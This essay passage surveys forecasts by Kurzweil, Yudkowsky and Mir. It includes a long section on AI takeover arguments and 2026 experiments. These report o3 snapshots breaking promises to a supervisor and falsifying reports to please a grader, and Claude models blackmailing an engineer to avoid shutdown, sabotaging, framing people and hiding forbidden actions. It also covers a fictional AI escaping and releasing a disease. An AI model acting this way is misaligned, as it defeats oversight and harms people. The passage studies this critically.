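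If surgeons replaced a person's neurons with electronic equivalents a few at a time, and neither the person nor their friends noticed a change at any stage, the person would seem to survive. Yet the result would be the same as if someone had copied the person and then destroyed the original. But every living body constantly replaces its atoms, and nobody thinks people die of that. Kurzweil was drawn to the view that a person is a pattern, like the shape water keeps as it flows round a rock, but he admitted that the possibility of a copy was a problem for this view. He also held that no objective test can show whether something is conscious, so outsiders could not check afterwards who had survived.

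The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different worry, about how much a person changes rather than what the new parts are made of. "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you," she writes in a passage that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes. Gradual replacement by exact equivalents doesn't address her worry, because Kurzweil's merged people would be vastly more intelligent than their old selves. In the same article, Kurzweil calls the expansion of thought "the definition of humans". That bears on whether the enhanced beings would be human, but leaves open whether any of them would be the same person as before the merger.

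Kurzweil's plan to re-create his dead father as an AI has the same gap, because a likeness could comfort him without bringing his father back. He says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the result could be "more like my father than my father would be" if he had lived, but concedes that philosophically it may not be his father.

### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil's admirers often cite an accuracy of 86% for his predictions. The figure comes from his own 2010 report, The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, which reviews 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the breakdown, in which 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The figure still appears in the full title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026).

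Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had outside judges rate predictions from the same book. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them in random order as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Each volunteer rated at least ten statements and one rated all 172, for a total of 531 ratings. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the predictions more harshly, though Armstrong trusted its results less because he had not randomised the order. In 2020 he repeated the exercise, with 34 volunteers rating 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019.

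| Predictions for | Judges | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | – | – |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Armstrong did not think 42% was a poor result for forecasts ten years ahead, many of them quite specific. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". There is no baseline for comparison, though, because nobody asked other forecasters to predict the same things in 1999.

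Much of the gap between the scores comes from wording. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. He was half right if this counts as two predictions, but wrong if it counts as one. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, while Armstrong's own trial of ten predictions had put it at about half.

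A loose reading can also make a prediction true but uninformative. In 2005 Kurzweil was telling audiences that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, that was false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that if it meant only that small devices would replace desktop machines, it was already true when he said it, because many of his listeners probably had such devices in their pockets.

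Dates also make predictions hard to grade. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* gave its volunteers the example of a pandemic forecast, which would count as false or weakly false if it said "in 2018" but true or weakly true if it said "around 2018". Volunteers also had to ignore COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019, which was false that year but became true a few months later for reasons unrelated to accelerating technology.

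The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. They judged all five, which concerned virtual reality or artificial touch, to be false. He also wrongly predicted that computers would run on nanotubes. He did better on software. Real-time captions, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks arrived more or less as he predicted, though some were late. He did worse on economics. In a section heading of his 2001 essay, he claimed that the growth of the 1990s "was not a bubble", although technology shares had already been falling for ten months when the essay was published.

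### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's central prediction is that AI will reach human level by 2029, and he has bet money on it. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

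Turing left most of the details open. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled them in:

- Three human judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

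The computer has to meet both conditions. The human participants must have no enhancement from machine intelligence, inside or outside their heads. If Kurzweil is right about the 2030s, such people would have been hard to find had the bet run much longer.

Language models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had people chat for five minutes with a person and a model side by side and then pick the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the person. Without those instructions, it did much worse.

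That result resembles the ranking condition in the Kapor bet, but a five-minute test is much easier to pass than a two-hour one. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, Kurzweil said he doubted that even a 15-minute test would be enough. People also disagree about what a pass would mean. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three views: language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, they have passed without being intelligent, or they have not passed.

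Kurzweil's bet that a computer will pass the Turing Test runs until the end of 2029. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put his chance of winning at 85%, in response to a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

### Objections from Allen, Modis and Horgan

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in the 2011 *Technology Review* article "The Singularity Isn't Near". They allowed that a Singularity might come one day, but not by 2045. They argued that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics and that such trends can end. They also argued that human-level software would require a deep understanding of how the mind works, which becomes harder to gain as scientists learn more because each discovery reveals further complications. They called this the "complexity brake".

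Kurzweil replied that plenty of reliable laws describe the overall result of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the gas as a whole is easy to predict. He also thought that Allen overestimated the complexity of the brain. The genome has to specify the brain's initial design, and in the 2001 essay he estimated that the genome, without its repetitions, holds about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. This limits the length of the design's description, but people might still take a long time to understand it, since even a short program can be very hard to follow.

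The complexity brake has proved a poor forecast of AI progress. By late 2026, AI systems had settled famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. AI Impacts had suggested resolving the dispute with better measures of progress in neuroscience, but developers built these systems without first finding out how the brain does such things. Allen and Greaves were much closer to the truth about the brain itself. Three years before Kurzweil's deadline, nobody is near a complete working account of it, and the merger depends on that kind of knowledge far more than AI did.

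Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, disputed Kurzweil's claim that progress is exponential. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of milestones in the history of life and technology as evidence for acceleration. Modis argued that natural growth follows S-curves, which look just like exponentials early on. He thought the pace of change was already close to its peak and that major milestones would soon start to arrive further apart. Kurzweil answers that progress follows a chain of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. By 2001 that had happened four times in computing, which is a short record for a forecast that runs to 2045.

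Modis has been partly right about hardware. Nanotubes did not replace silicon, and computing per dollar is years behind what Kurzweil's formula predicted. But AI has also advanced through better algorithms and much larger budgets, so slower gains in computing per dollar did not hold it back. Technological change does not appear to have slowed since 2020.

The science journalist John Horgan attacked the idea of merging with machines in "The Consciousness Conundrum", a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*. Neuroscientists don't know the neural code, the rules by which patterns of electrical pulses become perceptions, memories and decisions. Until they do, Horgan argued, talk of downloading knowledge into brains or copying minds into computers is closer to religion than to science.

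The 2001 essay contains the beginnings of a reply. Kurzweil described an experiment in San Diego in which artificial neurons, connected to those of spiny lobsters, produced the same kind of activity as a fully biological network. He also cited Lloyd Watts's computer model of human hearing, which can locate and identify sounds using far less computation than the neurons it imitates. Both examples are good reasons to think that engineers can imitate parts of the brain without working out every detail. They don't help much with writing a new fact into someone's memory, which would require knowing how that particular brain stores facts. Horgan's objection has held up best of the three. Implants now let some paralysed people move a cursor by thought, but these implants only need to detect the movement a person intends.

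## Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone

Kurzweil said little in 2001 about why machines far smarter than people would stay friendly. Yudkowsky has spent most of his career on that problem, and he predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill every person on Earth. He originally wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible. He still believes in an intelligence explosion but is no longer confident that it would turn out well.

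### From hurrying the Singularity to fearing it

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he took Vinge's *True Names* out of the library and read a sentence about human history reaching a point where extrapolation breaks down. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled deciding at once that Vinge was right and that this would be his life's work. Within months, at seventeen, he published an online essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which opens with the same arithmetic as Solomonoff's speed explosion. In *Sites*, the email announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the essay's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" and promised an explanation of why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. So he held something close to the strong event horizon claim, yet felt sure that whatever lay beyond the horizon was worth reaching quickly.

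He reasoned that either some things really are good or nothing is. If some things are, a superintelligence would discover them better than people can and would act on them. If nothing is, no outcome is worse than any other, so there is nothing to lose by building the machine. The weak point is the assumption that the machine would act on what it discovered, since it could work out exactly what people mean by "good" and have no inclination to pursue it.

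*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity. Yudkowsky and two supporters founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2001 he had noticed that an AI's goals might be a problem, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a design that was supposed to make an AI benevolent. But he didn't yet feel that the project could fail. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he compares his attitude to that of a teenager who knows about car accidents and still doesn't wear a seat belt.

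That changed in late 2002, when he asked what his 1997 AI proposals would actually have done. He credits a better understanding of optimisation. An optimiser searches through possible outcomes for the ones that score best by its goal. Yudkowsky concluded that very few of the goals a machine could have would lead to a world people want, so anyone who builds one without knowing how to give it such a goal will almost certainly give it a wrong one. When he explained this to other would-be builders, they asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't get lucky. He decided that the only policy that could have saved his younger self was to refuse to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

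Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied in the comments that this policy was risky too. He expected solving the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so whoever insisted on doing that first would probably lose the race. Another reader answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could be beneficial. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, he imagined one that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish when nobody needed it.

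Yudkowsky's early forecasts were poor, and critics have used them against his later ones. Ben Garfinkel originally planned to write in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that "some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised he wasn't sure he could defend that. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason not to take his new prediction on trust, but it matters less when judging his argument, which other people can check.

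### The argument of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky wrote the fullest popular version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The argument comes down to five premises:

1. Developers grow AIs by training them and do not design their goals.
2. Training yields goals that differ from the ones the developers intended.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have reasons to take the resources people live on and to resist correction.
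4. It would win the resulting conflict.
5. The first attempt must therefore succeed, because nobody would survive to make a second.

A language model is a list of billions of numbers that start out random. The training program has the model predict the next word of a text, works out how to change each number to make the right word slightly more likely, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this over trillions of words. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrast the result with traditional software, which programmers write by hand. Engineers understand the training procedure well, but nobody chose the final numbers or can yet explain most of what they do. Few AI researchers would dispute this, but it doesn't prove much on its own, since nobody designed the brains of dogs either.

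Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue that goals drift away from whatever the training rewarded. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, and it produced creatures with a taste for sweet food, which was a good guide to calories when the sweetest things around were fruit and honey. People have since invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. The mismatch between what people want and what natural selection favoured existed all along, but it showed only once people were clever enough to give themselves new options. A machine that behaves well in training might have a similar mismatch. When Yudkowsky writes that an AI "wants" something, he means that it steers towards it, as a chess program steers towards protecting its king. He leaves open whether it feels anything.

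More energy and matter would help an AI reach almost any goal, and being switched off or retrained would make that harder. So even an AI that is indifferent to people could have reasons to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky expects people to die mostly as a side effect, for example because the AI's power stations heat the planet more than humans can survive. The AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival.

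The fifth premise is that developers can run as many tests as they like on an AI too weak to take over, but the test that matters comes when it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching space probes, which engineers can check thoroughly on the ground but usually can't repair after launch. They don't think anyone is close to being able to build a superintelligence under those conditions, so they call for an international ban. They suggest that inspectors monitor any site with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. MIRI's online resources for the book include a draft treaty.

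In *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected safety groups. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Most people who work on AI safety, including Alexander, are much less certain than MIRI that superintelligence will kill everyone.

Some of the difference comes from how people combine the premises. If each of the five had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 59% chance. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, multiplied six such estimates in 2021 and put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he later raised to over 10%. Soares and Yudkowsky distrust this method because, they argue, anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and doubting each one a little.

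### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a comparison with chess to argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, without predicting how. Someone playing Stockfish, a free program far stronger than any human, can't predict its tenth move but can be nearly certain of losing. The book also tells a story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, makes money online and releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this story.

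Yudkowsky had used the comparison in his 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence". Unpredictable moves alone are not a sign of strength, because a player who moves at random is also unpredictable, and loses. As with Deep Blue, the forecast depends on knowing the player's goal and how well it plays.

With a superintelligence, though, the argument assumes that nobody knows the machine's final goal, so it relies on the premise about resources. If nearly every final goal gives a machine reasons to take control, people can foresee a struggle for control without knowing which goal the machine has.

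The prediction also requires that superior skill be enough to overcome humanity's advantages. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against even the most intelligent opponent. Skill matters much more in chess, where a version of the engine Leela specialised for starting without its queen still beats most club players in fast games. Humanity would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and people, and no one knows how much intelligence it would take to overcome that.

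Yudkowsky and Soares think the real world favours the cleverer side more than chess does, because a chess player knows all the legal moves. They give the example of the Aztecs, who could not have guessed from seeing a Spanish ship what a gun would do. The example only partly supports their point, because smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies also helped the Spaniards, although an AI could presumably recruit people too.

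### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

How far ahead an AI could get before anyone reacted depends on how quickly it could improve itself. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not specify how large each successive improvement would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky named this quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the thinking power gained by using existing thinking power to make minds larger, faster or better designed.

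Suppose an AI needs one year of work to double the speed at which it does research. It then works twice as fast, but the next doubling may need more work because the easy improvements are gone. That doubling will take less than a year only if it needs less than twice as much work as the first.

| Work needed for each doubling | First three doublings take | Time to become 32 times as fast | Time to become 1,024 times as fast |
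|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last one | 12, 6 and 3 months | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| Twice the last one | 12, 12 and 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| Three times the last one | 12, 18 and 27 months | 13 years | 113 years |

Growth speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much. So an AI could keep improving itself for a century without an intelligence explosion.

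Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution, during which our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so he argued that natural selection would have stopped favoring larger brains if the returns had fallen off sharply. He also warned against reading too much into Moore's law, because the engineers designing the chips did not speed up as the chips did.

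The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density had doubled about twenty times in between, so by a rough calculation each doubling took only about 15% more work than the last, far below the tipping point. But this calculation favors Yudkowsky's argument, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make its designers twice as productive, and they also need factories and experiments that faster thinking doesn't speed up.

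### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson accepted that AI could bring very fast growth but disputed that it would happen in one place. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument that he and Yudkowsky began on a shared blog in 2008. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a single AI rapidly surpassing the rest of the world, perhaps within days.

Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations, which spread as firms sell their improvements, rivals copy them, and staff change jobs. A project with one per cent of a field's talent depends on the other 99 per cent for most of its ideas, so it can't easily get far ahead of the rest. He pointed to farming and industry, which each greatly raised the growth rate of the whole economy without one farm or factory taking over the world. He thought that after the next such jump the economy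 might double every month or so, with many people and companies sharing the gains.

Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, but humans developed far more than three or four times as much technology, and chimpanzees got no share of the growth. He also doubted that an AI could trade improvements to its own design with competitors. Hanson thought the human advantage came mostly from sharing knowledge through culture.

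Hanson came closer than Yudkowsky to predicting how the work of developing AI would be shared. Training takes enormous budgets, the models learn from text that millions of people wrote, and no company has kept an important method to itself for long. Yudkowsky was closer on design, since one general approach, large neural networks trained on a great deal of data, has replaced dozens of specialised systems. Neither point settles what happens once AIs do most of the research.

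Even a slow and widely shared takeoff would not make people safe by itself. It would give them more time, and many AIs would check one another's power. But Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be good at bargaining with one another, and he sees no reason for them to include people in their deals.

### What experiments in 2026 found about AI goals

The premise that training yields unintended goals is the easiest of the five to test on existing models, but it is hard to test by watching them in training. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues what its developers intend behaves the same as one that pursues high scores.

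Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a long reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

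A snapshot from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that favored completing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that favored honesty. An early snapshot was much less sensitive, at 40% and 24%. Before reading any of the documents, the late snapshot broke its promise at a rate close to 87%. The pattern was similar in a test that gave the models an incentive to falsify reports, and on average across coding tasks where the only conflict was over style, such as single or double quotation marks. In the style tests, the grader's influence grew over the run, while the results of conflicts between users, company leaders and a fictional European law changed little.

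These results support the premise, since training increasingly produced something other than what the developers wanted, and ordinary tests would not have shown the difference. They give much weaker support to the book's picture of strange, unforeseeable goals, because the training rewards the grader's approval and researchers had predicted for years that models might come to seek it. Højmark and colleagues also caution that they studied a single run and mostly short tasks.

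Work at Anthropic partly supports the opposite conclusion. In a 2025 test, Claude 4 models read a fictional company's email and learned that an engineer was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this and similar behaviour. It measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three tests that tempted it to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone.

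| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

In the last row's training examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the training looked quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also misbehaved least overall in a separate, broader audit. Training on near-copies of the test improved test scores without making the models better behaved in general. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments,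 improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

So developers can sometimes give a model a disposition that carries over to new situations, which the book's evolution story gives no reason to expect. The table also contains evidence for Yudkowsky, since ten thousand demonstrations of the right action barely helped. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating, which is close to the problem in o3. A reader of *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a post about this kind of training, objected that the model may have learned a proxy that only coincides with ethical values in these settings. That is a real possibility, and in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could still end up with different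 values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, gave a less encouraging account in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training, which aims to make an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The update summarises a team's experience and is not a controlled experiment, but it covers newer models than the ones Kutasov and colleagues mostly used.

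The evidence fits a weaker premise than the book's. Training often produces something other than what developers intended, and they can't reliably tell in advance when it will. That alone makes building a superintelligence reckless. But extinction would be nearly certain only if the superintelligence's goals were so far from human ones that people had no place in them, and the experiments don't show that.

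Present models may be fairly close to people. In *Persona selection model*, Anthropic argues that AI assistants behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to build this in. This fits the blackmail study, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a test gave it another name, as though it had slipped into the role of an AI from science fiction. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem "pretty well aligned", though he did not expect this to settle the question for later models. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an actress can learn to imitate drunks perfectly without getting drunk. On this view, a model's human manner is evidence that it can predict human behaviour but doesn't show what goals it has.

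### Replies from Christiano and the book's reviewers

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book. One is that its prediction of doom can't be falsified. Others, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and by Carlsmith, dispute its premises.

MacAskill thinks the comparison with evolution is weak because evolution could not look ahead. Developers can test an AI in thousands of artificial situations, examine its internal workings and retrain it when they dislike what they find. He also argues that slightly wrong goals need not be catastrophic, because a cautious AI might prefer to agree with people on a guaranteed share of the future rather than gamble on taking all of it. The case for the fourth premise includes the reply that a superintelligence sure of winning would not be gambling, and that people could enforce the agreement only while they were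 still strong enough to threaten the AI.

In "How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?", Carlsmith accepts that AI motivations might be alien but denies that this makes them deadly. He argues that an AI doesn't have to share human values fully. It has to refuse to seize power in the situations it actually meets, and a strange mind could do that reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that those situations will eventually include real chances to take over, which no training could have safely offered. The o3 snapshots are a small example of this problem, because the model behaved well only until its beliefs about who was grading it changed.

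Paul Christiano has argued that even a misaligned superintelligence might let people live. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the machine could spare it and still use nearly all of that light. It would only need to care about people a tiny amount, and a model that learned from human writing might well care that much. Yudkowsky answered a version of this argument in 2024 by pointing to Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire. The same fraction of his $170 billion fortune is $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. The example shows that someone can refuse to give up even a tiny share of what they have, but Christiano's argument was about a machine that cares a little, and Arnault presumably gives some money away. Soares has a stronger reply. The machine might care a little about something slightly different from the welfare of living people, and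 it could then satisfy that concern in a way people would find horrible. The dispute therefore depends again on how closely training can match an AI's goals to the intended ones.

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how much people can learn before an AI is first able to take over. In "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer" (2022), he agreed that safety measures will have to work that first time, but thought Yudkowsky wrongly conflated this with the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. He expects AI to improve itself by doing ordinary research, much as humans do, and to speed up the economy visibly before anything drastic happens. During that period, weaker AIs could do much of the work on aligning stronger ones. His test for this gradual change is whether world output doubles over some four-year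 period before it first doubles within a single year. The disagreement over speed also led the two men to bet on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky relied too heavily on his own lack of success, at a time when society had put very little effort into the problem.

Alexander and MacAskill both noted that Sable becomes dangerous through a sudden jump in ability, which leaves people no time to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their argument doesn't depend on the story. They argue that even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first AI that people can't stop, and lessons from the last one they could have stopped may not apply to it.

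*Returning to ARC*, a post about the Alignment Research Center that Christiano founded, gives this some support from outside MIRI. It argues that even optimists about monitoring and control typically expect the methods to stop working at some point. By then, people with only untrusted AIs to advise them would not recognise malicious behaviour even if someone pointed it out. Nobody knows when that point will come, and according to the post, all the methods could plausibly fail before AI is broadly superhuman. A gradual approach would then give people years of practice, but only on systems whose behaviour they could still judge.

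## Andrey Mir's prediction that media evolution ends with humans fused with AI

Yudkowsky's forecast depends on what goals a superintelligence would have. Mir pays little attention to those goals and focuses on AI's users, who he thinks will either fuse with AI or be replaced by it.

Mir worked as a newspaper journalist in Moscow for about twenty years under his full name, Andrey Miroshnichenko, then moved to Toronto in his forties and became a media theorist (Kuhns, 2024, *MIR-RORING McLUHAN IN THE DIGITAL ERA*). He builds on the ideas of Marshall McLuhan, who taught English literature in Toronto for more than thirty years.

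### McLuhan's extensions and his four questions

McLuhan used "medium" to mean anything people make that adds to what their bodies or minds can do. Mir lists McLuhan's standard examples in an essay that Big Think adapted from *The Digital Reversal* (2025). A hammer extends the fist, a wheel the feet and a hut the skin, while electronic media extend the central nervous system to all of humankind. McLuhan thought each extension also took something away, which he compared to an amputation. People who drive everywhere walk less, and people who store phone numbers in a device stop remembering them. These effects come from using the medium, whatever its content, and McLuhan summed this up in his slogan "the medium is the message".

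In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan wrote that mechanical tools had extended the body and electric technology had extended the nerves. He predicted that the "final phase" of these extensions would be "the technological simulation of consciousness", when all of society would share in the process of knowing, much as it already shared sights and sounds.

The book came out a year before Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. Good imagined a machine that would surpass human thinking, while McLuhan imagined an extension of human thinking, in which people would still be the ones who knew things. He wrote in the same book that computers promised a "Pentecostal condition" of universal understanding. But McLuhan was a devout Catholic, and in a private 1969 letter to the philosopher Jacques Maritain he called the electronic imitation of spiritual unity "a blatant manifestation of the Anti-Christ".

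Late in life McLuhan reduced his method to four questions that one can ask about any medium. His son Eric completed the book about them, *Laws of Media* (1988), after his death. For the car, the answers go roughly like this:

1. What does it enhance? Speed and private travel.
2. What does it make obsolete? The horse and buggy.
3. What does it retrieve from the past? The knight in shining armour, who also went about alone in a metal shell.
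4. What does it reverse into when people push it to its limit? The traffic jam.

Media ecologists call a set of four answers a tetrad, and they make up tetrads partly for fun. In *ANDREY MIR's Digital Reversals, 2025*, Kahn gives two more reversals, in which money becomes credit and the phone camera becomes surveillance.

Mir's forecast relies on the fourth question. That question works well for cars because the cause of the reversal is obvious. Roads have limited room, so beyond a certain number, each extra driver slows the others. It is much harder to say what limit money reached when it turned into credit. People who apply McLuhan's rule know to look for a reversal, but they still have to find its cause and direction themselves.

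### The Axial Age in reverse

Mir answered all four of McLuhan's questions for digital media in *Digital Future in the Rearview Mirror* (2024). He wrote, in a sentence Kling quotes in *Mir McLuhanism*, that digital media enhance the exchange of information, make offline life obsolete, retrieve orality and reverse literacy. Orality here means the way people think and deal with one another where nobody writes. Mir's answer about literacy departs slightly from McLuhan's test, because McLuhan asked what a medium itself turns into and Mir describes what digital media do to an older one.

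Mir's history of literacy starts from the classicist Eric Havelock's argument that writing separated the knower from the known. Readers can stand back and examine written words because they last, whereas spoken words vanish and both speaker and listener are caught up in the occasion. Mir's example is that Homer sang of beautiful wine and beautiful armour, but it took Aristotle, who wrote, to consider beauty in the abstract.

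Mir uses this idea to explain what the German-Swiss philosopher Karl Jaspers called the Axial Age. In *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949), Jaspers pointed out that Greek philosophy, Confucianism, Buddhism and the Hebrew prophets all appeared between about 800 and 300 BCE, in regions that had little contact with one another. He thought this was when people first became aware of existence as a whole and of their own limits. He called the period axial because he thought all of history turned on it, as Christian history turns on the birth of Jesus. He believed history was heading towards a united humankind, under either a world empire or a voluntary world order. He admitted he couldn't find a single decisive cause for the Axial Age.

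Mir's answer is writing, especially the alphabet. He takes much of this from *The Alphabet Effect* (1986) by Robert Logan, a Toronto physicist and former collaborator of McLuhan's, who credited the phonetic alphabet with helping to produce monotheism, codified law, individualism, deductive logic and abstract science. China is hard to fit into this account because it was one of Jaspers's Axial cultures but its script is not alphabetic. In *An Appreciation and Preview of Andrey Mir's Book*, Logan (2024) raises this as his only caveat and notes that Mir devotes a chapter to China.

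India is a difficult case even if writing in general caused the Axial Age. Buddhists passed on the Buddha's teaching from memory for several centuries before they wrote it down. Apart from the much older Indus script, which nobody can read, the earliest Indian inscriptions that historians can date securely come from the third century BCE, when the Axial Age was ending. Merchants may have written on perishable materials before then. Still, if one of the main Axial cultures developed its ideas mostly through speech, losing the habit of reading would not necessarily undo what the Axial Age achieved.

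Mir believes that digital media are quickly reversing the shift from oral to literate culture. The original shift took five or six centuries, so people could adapt over many generations. Mir places the reversal in an "Axial Decade", the long 2010s between the rise of social media and the rise of generative AI. People type their posts but use them like speech, to get a quick reaction from an audience. Mir argues that the standard of truth also changes. People in an oral culture judge a claim by who makes it, so people online may doubt even that two plus two is four if Hitler said it.

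Martin Gurri, a former CIA media analyst and a friend of Mir's, finds the evidence mixed. In Mercatus Center's *The Fifth Wave*, a review of the 2024 book, he notes that three-quarters of Americans read books and that most readers still prefer print. People choose texting over phoning by two to one, and many online quarrels start from a newspaper article. Oral cultures also need long memories and attention spans, but Mir says that attention spans have fallen sharply. Mir allows for some of this when he writes of "a new hybrid state of mind". That description is sensible, but a hybrid of speech and writing is new, so it would be a poor guide to a future that Mir infers from history running backwards.

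### The argument for a final reversal

The prediction itself appears in pieces across the two books. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Media extend people into their environment.
2. People keep improving any technology until it reaches its full potential. Mir calls this the technological imperative.
3. The full potential of media is total immersion, in which people "sense no world at all" except through media.
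4. A medium that reaches its limits reverses.
5. Digital media have reached their limits of speed, scope and number of users.
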